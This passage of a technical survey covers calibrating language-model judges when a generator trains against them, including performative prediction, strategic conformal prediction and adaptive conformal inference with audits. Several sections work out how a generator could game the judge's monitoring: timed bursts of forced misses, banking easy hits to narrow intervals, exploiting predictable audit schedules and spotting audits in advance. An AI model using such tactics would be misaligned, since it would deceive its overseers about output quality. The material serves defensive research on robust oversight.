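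Suppose a judge's scores separate right from wrong answers exactly at 0.6 before any gaming, and raising a score by 0.1 lowers Contestant's payoff by 1. Contestant will then raise a score by anything less than 0.2 to get an answer accepted. If Jury accepts scores from 0.6 upwards, every answer that started above 0.4 is accepted. If Jury instead sets the threshold at 0.8, only answers that started above 0.6 are accepted. The verdicts are then correct again, although Contestant now has to inflate the scores of many right answers.

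For costs of this simple kind, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

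A learner that anticipates people's responses using a badly wrong cost function can do worse than one that ignores their inputs. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear regression in which people shift their inputs to raise their predicted value. In one dimension, with a true coefficient of 1, a learner that overestimates the cost of shifting fivefold has an avoidable squared error of about 3.2, compared with 1 for predicting zero for everyone. The paper proposes estimating the cost function from data collected before and after a model's release. A finite number of releases can't identify an arbitrary cost function, so the paper restricts it to Bregman divergences, a family that includes squared distance.

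Keeping the judge's rule secret doesn't remove the problem. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) covers the case where Contestant has to estimate a hidden rule. If Jury designs the rule for a Contestant who knows it exactly, small errors in Contestant's estimate can make the rule fail completely. A generator in reinforcement learning is in a similar position, because it learns about the judge only through the scores of the outputs it samples.

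### Stable maps and optimal maps

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop the cost function and work directly with its consequences. A model with parameters θ leads to a distribution D(θ) of inputs and labels. Its performative risk is its expected loss on that distribution, and there are two natural targets:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of all models on the distribution that it brings about itself, so retraining on fresh data would return the same model.
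- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which takes into account that a different model would have led to a different distribution.

A recalibration map fitted with the Brier score and free to take any value in each score band is stable exactly when it is calibrated on the outputs the generator produces in response to it. The optimal map needn't be calibrated. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of parameters, the stable forecast for one type of coin is 0.75, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 0.83, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast does better because it makes the coin more predictable.

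Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close if the distribution responds weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can, in general, be far from optimal, so they give conditions under which a developer can minimise performative risk directly.

### Repeated recalibration in one score band

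An owner who notices that a map has become inaccurate will usually collect new labels and refit it, and the generator then responds to the new map. The response rules below are made up to illustrate what can happen next in the score band with sound solutions and persuasive errors. The true share of correct outputs in that band is 0.95 − 0.8b, where b is the share of persuasive errors.

Suppose the generator can rewrite some of its wrong answers to reach the band, and does so more often when the band's published probability is higher. Under a mild response, b equals the published probability g. Under a stronger one, b = 1.5g − 0.3, cut off at 0 and 1. The owner first publishes 0.87, fitted when b was 0.1, and then publishes the new true share after each response.

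| Round | Published, mild response | True share afterwards | Published, strong response | True share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Eventually | 0.53 | 0.53 | alternates | alternates |

With the mild response, refitting settles at a published probability of 0.53. The map is calibrated again, so a calibration test would not detect that the share of correct outputs in the band has fallen from 87% to 53%. With the strong response, the published probability keeps swinging between 0.15 and 0.95, and each new map is wrong by 0.8 as soon as the generator responds.

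Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem explains the difference. For squared loss and a single published number, refitting converges if the true share moves by less than the published probability does. In the mild response, the true share moves 0.8 times as far, so each refit cuts the distance to the stable point by a fifth, and getting within 0.01 takes 16 refits, each with fresh labels. In the strong response, it moves 1.2 times as far. A stable point still exists, at 0.54, but refitting moves away from it. Publishing a value halfway between the current one and the new estimate would reach the stable point quickly, with successive values of 0.87, 0.51 and 0.54. This is a form of Perdomo and colleagues' repeated gradient descent, although their theorem for that method guarantees convergence only for weaker responses than this one.

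Optimising performative risk wouldn't fix the outputs. Under the mild response, the published value with the lowest Brier score is 0.52, almost the same as the stable one. An owner who cared only about correct outputs would publish 0, since b would then be 0 and 95% of the band would be correct, but the map would be off by 0.95. In this example, an accurate high score attracts the errors, so the owner has to choose between calibration and good outputs.

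### Strategic Conformal Prediction

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) builds the generator's response into the calibration step. The owner lists possible alterations, each a function Δ that turns an input x into an altered input Δ(x), and should include the one that leaves x unchanged. For each calibration case, the owner computes the residual under every alteration and keeps the largest. The owner then applies split conformal prediction, using these largest residuals in place of the ordinary ones.

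Suppose the 1-to-5 judge gives an answer 3.0, and the human rating is 3. The judge gives the same answer 3.4 when flattery is added and 3.9 when the tone is confident. The residuals are 0, 0.4 and 0.9, and the answer contributes the largest of these, 0.9.

If the original cases are exchangeable, so are their largest residuals, and the usual rank argument gives

P(Y ∈ C(Δ(X)) for every listed Δ) ≥ 1 − α.

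The guarantee covers all the listed alterations at once, so it holds whichever of them the generator uses. It is an average over calibration sets, but Csillag and colleagues also bound the coverage for a single set. With 1,000 labels and a 90% target, coverage is at least 86% for 95% of calibration sets.

The theorem also assumes that an alteration leaves the label unchanged, and that it may depend on the judge but not on the calibrated limit r. To handle the second assumption, Csillag and colleagues suggest listing the best responses to all possible limits. They build these lists by maximising a benefit minus a cost, by running a simulator (which could be a language model), or by random search, where each step tries a few small changes and keeps the most favourable one.

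If the true response isn't on the list, coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between it and the closest listed response. For deterministic alterations, this bound is nearly useless, because two alterations that differ even slightly on every input are at distance 1. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend adding randomness to the listed alterations. With random search, calibrating for a given number of steps protects the owner against any smaller number, but not in general against a larger one.

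The experiments used nine tabular datasets, including one in which students try to hide their risk of dropping out and one in which spammers try to evade a filter, with a target of 90% coverage. Under simulated responses, ordinary conformal prediction covered between 6% and 78% of cases, depending on the dataset, the model and the type of response. The strategic version covered 87% to 92%. Retraining the underlying model against the simulated responses raised ordinary coverage, but not to the target. On the dropout data, coverage rose from about 50% to 75%.

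The strategic method's success here is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calibration and test data came from the same kinds of simulated response, and the theorem already predicts coverage near 90% in that case. The set sizes are more informative. On one census dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person's income is above or below $50,000, the prediction sets grew by about 1.7 labels on average with the ordinary model. Since there are only two labels, most of the new sets must have contained both, which makes them useless. When Csillag and colleagues added noise to the responses so that they no longer matched the list, coverage held for small changes but failed for large ones.

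### Conformal prediction at a performative equilibrium

Prediction sets that guard against every listed response can be wider than necessary if the generator eventually settles on one of them. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) aim only for coverage at the point where retraining no longer changes the predictor. They call a set equilibrium-valid if it contains the label with probability at least 1 − α under D(f*), the data distribution induced by a performatively stable predictor f*.

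Their results depend on a sensitivity L, defined so that two predictors a distance d apart lead to distributions that differ by at most L·d in total variation. The main tool is a transfer theorem for an owner who retrains until the predictor is within ε of f*, publishes it, collects fresh labels from the resulting distribution, and applies split conformal prediction. The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α − Lε at the equilibrium.

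The penalty Lε applies only at the equilibrium. If the owner keeps the published predictor fixed and the generator has finished responding to it, new outputs come from the same distribution as the calibration labels, so ordinary conformal coverage holds for any L.

Mahrous and Di Pietro's "price of performativity" is the number of extra labels needed to reach the equilibrium accurately. If two response rules differ by δ for every published predictor, the equilibria they lead to can differ by δ/(1 − L). The owner must therefore estimate the response more precisely, and the number of labels grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². This factor is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. In the mild version of the score-band example, with the distribution measured on scores and labels, L is 0.8 and the factor is 25. The algorithm that achieves this rate also requires a smooth, strongly convex loss. For a more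 general algorithm, the factor can be as high as 1/(1 − L)³.

In simulations with a normally distributed outcome, the line they fitted implies that bringing excess misses below 2 percentage points takes about 200 samples at L = 0 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. In a partly simulated credit-scoring task, their method stayed near 90% coverage, while calibration on historical data fell well below that. These tests confirm that the theory describes models that satisfy its assumptions, but they do not estimate L for a real population.

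Mahrous and Di Pietro also claim a sharp threshold at L = 1. They state that if L is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee both equilibrium-valid coverage and a nontrivial set (one that excludes at least one label) in every environment. As stated, though, the impossibility isn't specific to strong feedback, because it also holds when L is below 1. Suppose outputs are correct half the time whatever the owner publishes. Then L is 0, yet the only set with 90% coverage contains both "right" and "wrong", which is trivial.

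The proof constructs two environments with L = 1, and this construction is more informative than the theorem. The true share of correct outputs is always slightly above the published probability in the first environment and slightly below it in the second. Refitting makes nearly all outputs correct in the first and nearly all wrong in the second. A narrow valid set exists in both, but the difference at any published value is too small for the available labels to show which set is right. The value L = 1 depends on the scale used to measure distance between predictors, since multiplying all distances by ten divides L by ten.

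According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that multicalibration is always achievable under feedback, with no limit on sensitivity. They argue that this doesn't contradict the claim, because calibrated probabilities needn't lead to useful sets. For example, the score band at its stable value of 0.53 is calibrated, but a 90% set there must contain both verdicts.

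Mahrous and Di Pietro contrast their approach with two others from 2025. Performative risk control, by Victor Li and colleagues, calibrates a threshold so that a chosen expected loss stays below a limit at every retraining step. Its sensitivity condition concerns how much that loss changes when the threshold moves. The method suits an owner who accepts or rejects outputs and wants to limit errors among those accepted, but it doesn't provide sets that cover the label. Allen Binny and Anushri Dixit study motion planning, where a controller adjusts its movement to account for uncertainty about its neighbours' paths, and the neighbours change their paths in response. Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly, but they focus on safe predictions of movement and don't analyse how many samples recalibration takes. Their setting is milder than that of a generator trained against a judge, because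 the neighbours have no reason to push a score upwards.

### Which assumptions a language-model generator meets

None of these experiments trains a language model against a judge, so applying the theory to one is a matter of inference.

Strategic classification and Strategic Conformal Prediction both assume that the generator's response doesn't change the label. Flattery, formatting and a confident tone fit this assumption if they don't affect the trusted verdict. Rewriting the reasoning or changing the final answer doesn't fit it, because the label applies to the text that the generator finally produces. Csillag and colleagues leave changing labels to future work, but their proof requires only that the largest residuals are exchangeable. An owner who can label the altered outputs could therefore compute each residual from the altered output's score and its own label.

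Best-of-n suits this extension because the owner knows the response exactly. The list could consist of the winners among 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 drafts. For each calibration problem, the owner labels up to six winners and keeps the largest residual. A 95% target then requires at least 19 problems. Using 19 takes at most 114 labels, compared with 624 for the worst-case method based on ordinary drafts. But with only 19 problems, the limit is the largest residual observed, so the intervals may be wide.

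Best-of-n also avoids the cycles of repeated refitting, because a strictly increasing map leaves the winning draft unchanged. One fit on labelled winners is enough until the judge, the generator or n changes. Reinforcement learning similarly avoids them if the training method replaces rewards with their quantiles. Cycles are a greater risk when the published value itself matters, as with an acceptance threshold or a reward that isn't rescaled.

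Performative prediction assumes that publishing the same map always leads to the same distribution. A generator still in training violates this assumption, as Wang's did when its outputs kept changing under a frozen map. If the owner refits the map and continues training the generator from its current weights, the next distribution also depends on every earlier map. Restarting from the original generator after each refit would come closer to satisfying the assumption, but would require a full training run per round.

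The generator's sensitivity to the recalibration map is also hard to bound. Harmless differences in wording can bring the total variation distance between the outputs of two training runs close to 1. The runs' joint distributions of scores and labels may be much closer, and intervals around the score depend only on these distributions, but measuring them requires labels from several complete runs. A stronger KL penalty should make the generator less sensitive to the map, but there may be no useful bound if the generator's output changes abruptly once a certain kind of error is rewarded.

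The two conformal theories also omit the generator's response to the wrapper itself. Csillag and colleagues' alterations don't depend on the calibrated limit, and in Mahrous and Di Pietro's model the distribution depends on the predictor but not on the set around it. If training rewards the lower end of the interval, the generator responds to that limit. The owner could train copies of the generator against many possible limits and calibrate on the worst results, but the guarantee wouldn't cover a generator that trains for longer or finds an error that no copy found. Updating the intervals online, as labels arrive, avoids the need for a response model.

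## Adaptive conformal inference against an adversarial sequence

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) needs no model of how the generator will respond. The judge's owner checks whether each interval contained the true label, widens the next interval after a miss, and narrows it slightly after a hit. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* and proved that its average error rate approaches the target for any sequence of inputs and labels, including one chosen by an adversary who has seen every earlier interval.

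### The update rule for a judge

Take the 1-to-5 judge again, with human ratings as labels and a target miss rate α of 0.1. Split conformal prediction uses one fixed quantile of the calibration residuals for every answer. ACI lets the quantile move. In round t the owner has a current level α_t and gives an answer with score S_t the interval from S_t − r_t to S_t + r_t, where r_t is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the residuals. A human then rates the answer. Let err_t be 1 if the rating falls outside the interval and 0 if it falls inside. The next level is

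α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is a small positive step size. If the level drops below 0, the interval contains every possible rating, and if it rises above 1, the interval is empty.

Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005 in their experiments. With a target miss rate of 10%, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each hit raises the level by 0.0005. Nine hits undo one miss, so the level returns to where it started only if one round in ten is a miss.

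The residuals can come from a fixed calibration set or from a moving window of recent labelled cases. Gibbs and Candès used a window of 1,250 trading days when predicting stock price volatility. They examined 12 stocks and plotted four for which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage over two-year periods stayed about as close to 90% as it would if misses were independent. They also replayed the 2020 US election night with about 3,000 counties, sorted by time zone. A fixed level lost coverage whenever the time zone changed, while ACI held it near 90%. Neither stock prices nor county vote counts react to the intervals, so these results are good evidence about drift but not about a generator that works against the judge.

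### Why the average error converges

The proof first shows that the level stays close to the range from 0 to 1. When the level is below 0, the interval contains every rating, so the next round is a hit and the level rises. When the level is above 1, the interval is empty, so the next round is a miss and the level falls. Each step is smaller than γ, so the level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

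Adding up the updates for rounds 1 to T gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ Σ(α − err_t),

and therefore

(1/T) Σ err_t − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / (Tγ).

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the right-hand side is at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

in absolute value. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, this bound is about 0.09 after 2,000 rounds and 0.009 after 20,000.

The bound limits an excess of misses more tightly than a shortfall. With these values, α₁ − α_{T+1} lies between −0.905 and 0.105, so the number of misses can exceed 10% of the rounds by at most 21 but can fall short of it by as many as 181. After 2,000 rounds, there must have been between 19 and 221 misses.

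The argument is arithmetic and doesn't involve exchangeability, density ratios or a fixed q. It holds even if the generator knows the judge, the current level and all past labels. The generator may also receive the lower end of the interval as its reward, which the theories of strategic response don't allow for. But the average would converge just as fast if the judge scored answers at random, because the proof uses only what happens when the interval is full or empty.

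The guarantee also applies only to average coverage. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) points out that, without assumptions about the sequence, only infinite intervals can ensure coverage in each round.

### Twenty-three errors in a row

Suppose the generator can force a miss whenever the interval doesn't span the whole scale, perhaps because it has found answers that the judge rates 5 and humans rate 1. The first 22 misses lower the level from 0.1 to 0.001. The 23rd lowers it to −0.0035, so the interval now spans the scale. If the generator then submits only answers that the intervals cover, the level returns to 0.1 after 207 rounds and the generator can repeat the attack.

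Each cycle has 23 misses in 230 rounds, which is exactly 10%. The generator therefore meets the owner's target while choosing when the misses happen. It could time them for the answers that matter most, or for the days when the owner compares it with a rival.

A larger step size shortens the run of misses:

| Step size γ | Bound on the average after 2,000 rounds | Misses in a row | Rounds to recover |
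|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.45 | 112 | 1,008 |
| 0.005 | 0.09 | 23 | 207 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 12 | 108 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 3 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2 | 18 |

Larger steps also make the intervals erratic when the generator is honest. If outputs are exchangeable and the quantiles are accurate, the level varies around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.015 for γ = 0.005 and about 0.05 for γ = 0.05. With the larger step, chance alone regularly pushes the level close to 0, which makes the interval nearly useless for a while.

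Updating the residuals helps a little. Suppose the owner uses the latest 1,250 residuals, and the generator's persuasive errors all have a residual of 3, larger than any other in the window. After 19 misses, the level is 0.0145 and persuasive errors make up 0.0152 of the window. The quantile is therefore 3, so the interval covers the next persuasive error and the run ends after 19 misses instead of 23.

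A generator can do much more damage by waiting. If it submits 1,800 easy answers that the judge rates exactly as humans do, every round is a hit and the level climbs from 0.1 to 1. The intervals shrink as the level rises, but they still contain these ratings. The generator can then force 223 misses in a row before the interval spans the scale. Over the 2,023 rounds, the miss rate is 11%, well within the bound. A long run of hits therefore doesn't protect against this attack, because the hits narrow the intervals.

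Gibbs and Candès also prove a bound on the error in individual rounds, but it doesn't apply to this generator. The theorem assumes a fixed scoring function and an environment that evolves as a Markov chain regardless of the level, whereas this generator's behavior depends on the level. The bound is also small only when the ideal level changes slowly, and here the ideal level jumps at the start and end of each run of misses.

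### Coverage without information

If the generator forces a miss at every opportunity, ACI settles into a cycle of ten rounds. One miss lowers the level from 0 to −0.0045. The interval then spans the whole scale for nine rounds while the level climbs back to 0, and the next round is a miss. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the owner learns nothing from the intervals because each one either spans the whole scale or misses.

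*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes almost the same behaviour as a way of "cheating". An algorithm that outputs the full set in 90% of rounds and the empty set in the other 10% meets a target of 90% average coverage on any data, without using the data.

A common safeguard is to bound regret as well as coverage. Regret is the algorithm's total quantile loss minus that of the best fixed half-width r in hindsight. At a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 per point when the interval is too narrow and 0.1 per point when it is too wide. The cheating algorithm has high regret whenever some moderate r would have worked. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that a bound on regret doesn't imply one on coverage, or the reverse, so each needs its own proof.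 Low regret doesn't guarantee useful intervals either. If the generator always submits answers with the largest possible residual, the best fixed interval is the full scale.

Full intervals would also disrupt training. If the reward is the lower end of the interval, every answer gets a 1 while the interval spans the scale, so the reward doesn't show the generator which answers are better. An owner who uses the intervals to decide which answers to accept could send answers with full intervals to a human instead. But the 10% limit on misses applies to all answers, not to the accepted ones alone. If the owner accepts a fifth of the answers and all the misses are among them, the intervals can be wrong for half of the accepted answers.

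### Labels that arrive late

ACI requires feedback after each round on whether the interval contained the label. It doesn't need the label itself unless the owner also updates the residuals. Gibbs and Candès list delayed and batched labels as an open problem.

Delayed labels give the generator more time before the first correction. Suppose that each label arrives 100 rounds late and the generator causes a miss in every round from the start. The level stays at 0.1 for the first 100 rounds and then needs 23 recorded misses to fall below 0, so the generator gets 123 misses in a row. The last 100 are still uncounted at that point, and they push the level down to −0.45. The interval spans the whole scale for about 1,000 rounds, most of them after the attack has ended. The miss rate over the full cycle is still 10%.

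*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) derives a delayed version of the identity behind ACI's guarantee. With delay, the level can move outside the range from 0 to 1 by an amount proportional to the longest delay, and the bound on the average loosens as that delay grows. A late label may also be out of date. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) separates the delay itself from the question of whether the label is still useful for the case the next interval has to cover. For a generator in training, a label from 100 updates ago describes outputs the generator may no longer write.

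### Predictable and random audits

Most owners can't afford to label every answer, so they would have to audit a sample. The timing of the audits then matters more than their number.

Suppose the owner labels every 20th answer and the generator knows the schedule. ACI holds the miss rate near 10% on the audited answers, but the other 19 in every 20 don't affect the level. If the generator can force misses on all of those, the overall miss rate is 95.5%, while the owner measures about 10%.

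Now suppose the owner instead decides by chance whether to label an answer, after the generator has submitted it. Each answer has a probability p of an audit, and the update becomes

α_{t+1} = α_t + (γ/p)(α − err_t) if the owner audits round t,

with no change otherwise. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) writes out this rule, which divides by the probability of seeing a label to make up for the labels that are missing. A miss has a probability p of counting and counts 1/p times as much, so its expected effect is the same as with full labelling. The generator can't change that by behaving well at particular times, because it doesn't know which times will count.

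The identity from the original proof now holds in expectation over the audits. For p = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, the bound after 2,000 rounds is 0.10, only slightly worse than the 0.09 for full labelling. But in a single run of that length, the random choice of rounds to audit adds a deviation of roughly 3 percentage points to the miss rate.

The intervals also change more abruptly. Each audited miss lowers the level by 0.09, so two are enough to take it from 0.1 to below 0. A generator that forces misses until then gets 40 in a row on average. The owner could avoid the large jumps by using a smaller γ, so that each audited miss again lowers the level by 0.0045. Stopping the generator would then take 23 audited misses, or about 460 rounds.

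Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, prove a similar guarantee for a method that also uses prior knowledge about the size of the residuals. Their bound worsens as the lowest audit probability falls. They tested the method by using wireless signal strength to locate devices in three buildings, with label probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Over 2,400 rounds, its miss rate approached the 10% target, while that of a Bayesian method without a coverage guarantee ended above it. The test confirms that sparse labels can be enough, but it doesn't show that randomly timed audits defeat an adversary, because it didn't include one.

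The protection disappears if the generator can recognise an audit in advance. If auditors label only certain kinds of prompt, for example, a generator could learn to answer those prompts honestly. The owner also needs correct labels. ACI controls only the rate of recorded misses, so if auditors overlook a third of the real ones, a recorded rate of 10% means a true rate of 15%. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies methods for such unreliable records. Overlooked misses are a particular worry with learned judges, because answers that fool a judge may also fool a hurried human.

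Some recent methods work with weaker feedback than a random sample of labels. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the learner sees the true label only if the prediction set contains that label. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses reactions such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down to decide when a language model should decline to answer. The method allows for an adversary that adapts to earlier rounds, and it aims to control the error among the answers the model gives. That target is closer to what an owner who accepts or rejects outputs needs. But user reactions are a poor substitute for trusted labels under strategic shift, because a persuasive wrong answer may well earn a thumbs-up.

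### Methods that react faster

The right step size for ACI depends on how quickly the data change, which the owner doesn't know beforehand. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, therefore run several copies of ACI side by side, each with a different step size (eight in their experiments, from 0.001 to 0.128). Each copy has a weight that shrinks when its quantile loss is high, and the method outputs either the weighted average of the copies' levels or the level of one copy picked at random according to the weights. After every round, the method shares a small part of the total weight equally among the copies, so one that did badly in the past can recover quickly when conditions change.

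The DtACI method was compared with two alternatives on simulated data whose mean jumped back and forth, first by small amounts, then by large ones, then by small ones again. DtACI changed its typical step size soon after each change in jump size. One of the alternatives, which weighs all past rounds about equally, was slow to raise its step size and never lowered it again.

DtACI keeps ACI's exact long-run guarantee only if its weights gradually become less responsive, which undermines its purpose of adapting to change. Gibbs and Candès found that the bias from keeping the weights responsive was too small to matter in their examples. They also prove a bound on the loss over every interval of a given length, but the bound is weak for short intervals. The theorem requires a largest step size above 1, so the bound on the average excess loss is more than 0.7 for a window of 500 rounds, while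 the average loss of a correctly set level on unshifted data is only about 0.045. The case for using DtACI over short periods therefore rests on the experiments, none of which includes an adversary.

Bhatnagar and colleagues extend the guarantee to windows of every length at once. Their method, SAOCP, starts a new copy of a simple online algorithm in every round. Most copies run for only a round or two, but a few run for thousands, so there is always one that started recently and one that draws on a long history. After 20,000 rounds, at most 14 copies, or a small multiple of that, are active at any time, and they take negligible computation compared with running a language model. The method requires a known limit on the residuals, which can't exceed 4 on a 1-to-5 scale. It also requires the size of each residual, not just whether the interval missed.

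On this scale, SAOCP's regret over any window of k rounds grows roughly in proportion to 4√k. For k = 23, that is about 0.8 per round before constants and logarithmic factors, nearly as much as the loss from an interval that falls one point short in every round. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out something like the 23-miss attack, and it becomes informative only over hundreds or thousands of rounds. Bhatnagar and colleagues report better coverage in local windows and smaller sets than earlier methods on time series and on images under distribution shift.

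Angelopoulos and colleagues change what the algorithm adjusts. Their simplest method, quantile tracking, skips the level and updates the half-width of the interval directly:

r_{t+1} = r_t + η(err_t − α).

If the half-width starts at 1, the step size η is 0.2 and persuasive errors have residuals of 3, each miss adds 0.18 to the half-width and each hit subtracts 0.02. The generator can cause 12 misses in a row, which raise the half-width to 3.16, and 108 hits then bring it back to 1. The misses still come in a burst and average 10% over the 120 rounds, but the interval stops growing once its half-width exceeds 3. At a half-width of 3.16, an answer with a score of 5 gets an interval from 1.84 to 5, where ACI would have covered the full scale. With residuals of at most 4, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most about 0.01 after 2,000 rounds.

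The full method, conformal PID control, borrows its structure from the controllers that engineers use to regulate machinery. It adds two parts to quantile tracking. The first responds to the running total of past coverage errors, which gives long-run coverage even if the residuals have no upper limit. The second is a separate model, the scorecaster, used to forecast the next residuals. In forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California with an 80% coverage target, the official ensemble's intervals missed in 8 of 10 weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21, compared with 3 of 10 under conformal PID control. The scorecaster had learned from similar errors in other states.

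The long-run guarantee holds whatever the scorecaster predicts. Whether the scorecaster would help against a generator depends on how regular the attacks are. It could learn to predict an attack every 230 rounds, but it would have no pattern to learn if the generator attacked at random times. It might do better with signals from the training process, such as a sudden rise in the judge's average score.

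### Coverage within groups and at each threshold

ACI can reach its target by covering every answer to easy problems and missing every answer to the hardest tenth. Multivalid prediction (MVP), a method from Bastani and colleagues, rules this out in the long run. The owner lists groups of inputs, which may overlap, and MVP aims for the target coverage within each group. It also aims for the target coverage among rounds that share the same threshold, which determines how wide a prediction set is. This second condition rules out the cheating algorithm, because its empty sets never contain the label. Both guarantees hold against an adversary who adapts to everything that has happened so far.

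This is an online counterpart of multicalibration, and the labels that arrive along the way allow it to correct for some problems that nobody anticipated. In the earlier example with misread problems, MVP would widen its intervals for answers that the arithmetic check leaves unflagged after misses occurred in that group, even though no feature identifies a misreading. Sound answers in the group would get wider intervals too.

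Guaranteeing coverage under more conditions requires more labels. For a group and threshold that occur together in n rounds, coverage can differ from the target by roughly 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Suppose a group makes up 2,000 of 20,000 answers and MVP spreads those 2,000 evenly over 20 thresholds. Each combination then has 100 rounds, so coverage can differ from the target by about 0.1, which is as large as the target miss rate.

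MVP is also slow to react. In simulations by Gibbs and Candès, it did slightly better than DtACI when the data were stationary, but failed to follow gradual or sudden changes. Gibbs and Candès designed DtACI, but the result makes sense because MVP picks the threshold with the best coverage record, and a long record takes a long time to change. A generator could exploit this by behaving well for long enough to establish a narrow threshold. The group guarantees limit how misses can be distributed across groups in the long run, but they don't limit when those misses occur.

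### Use with language-model judges

If the owner of a judge had a trusted label for every answer before the next update, they could use the labels as the reward and would not need a judge. Online calibration therefore makes most sense with occasional audits. In one of Agnihotri and Kapoor's training runs, auditing a random 5% of the answers would take 1,280 labels, about 13 for the 256 answers in each step.

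Training also proceeds in batches, and the owner must set the interval for a whole batch before seeing any of its labels. Suppose the owner then labels all 256 answers in a batch and every label falls outside its interval. With γ = 0.005, the level drops from 0.1 to −1.05. The interval then spans the whole scale for the next nine batches, after which the level is back at 0.1. The intervals can therefore miss every label in one batch out of ten while the average miss rate stays at 10%.

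Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, come closest to testing these methods on a judge under pressure. They consider a monitor that must either issue a prediction set or ask for the label, and so never finds out whether a set it issued was right. Their method, OCPQ, asks at random and uses the answers to estimate how well each of a list of possible thresholds would have done. It asks in a share T^(−1/3) of T rounds, and its expected coverage is at least

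β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where β is a parameter the user sets and M is the number of thresholds. Coverage here counts each request for a label as a miss. With 32 thresholds and 20,000 rounds, OCPQ asks for about 740 labels, and the guaranteed coverage is 0.17 below β. With a million rounds it asks for 10,000, and the shortfall is 0.05.

Skalse and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. They trained it on ordinary prompts, then tested it on 6,404 prompts rewritten to evade safety filters. Its accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts and 59% on the rewritten ones. With β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, OCPQ covered 72% of the rewritten prompts with sets that averaged three of the 14 classes. ACI, which received every label, produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the difference was modest given that OCPQ received only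 about 5% of the labels.

These prompts came from a fixed dataset, and nobody rewrote them in response to the thresholds. OCPQ's guarantee likewise covers only an adversary who may know the classifier and the algorithm in advance but must fix the whole sequence before the first round. It doesn't cover a generator in training, which sees which of its outputs succeed and changes accordingly. ACI's guarantee does cover such a generator, but ACI needs a label in every round.

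Work on conformal intervals for language-model judges, such as that of Sheng and colleagues, uses a fixed calibration set. No published experiment seems to have run an online method on a judge while a generator trained against it, so it is unknown whether real generators would produce bursts of misses like those in the examples. Gradient descent would not obviously produce errors with the timing a deliberate adversary would choose. A generator that found one persuasive error and kept using it would be more likely to widen the intervals to the full scale and keep them there.

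## Experiments on fixed responses: held-out gains and transfer between tasks

Most experiments on recalibrating language-model judges use a fixed set of responses that nobody has optimised against the judge. In the easiest version, the calibration and test responses are random parts of the same pool, so the recalibration map only has to generalise from one part to the other. In a harder version, researchers fit the map on one task and apply it to another.

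### What a map gains when nothing moves

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 methods for correcting ratings from 1 to 5. Four judges (GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B) produced about 62,600 ratings across five datasets that also had human ratings. The study fitted each method on up to 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%. Fourteen methods significantly improved on the raw judge. The median Spearman correlation with human ratings, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.494 both before and after correction. A non-decreasing map can't reverse the order of two answers, but the correlation also stayed the same for methods that can.

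The methods reduce different kinds of error. Isotonic regression lowered the median absolute error by 26%, to 0.57 points, and Platt scaling lowered it by 20%. But both moved the overall distribution of scores about 10% further from the human one. This is a side effect of predicting averages. If humans give half of the answers in a score band a 2 and the other half a 5, isotonic regression gives them all 3.5, a rating that no human chose.

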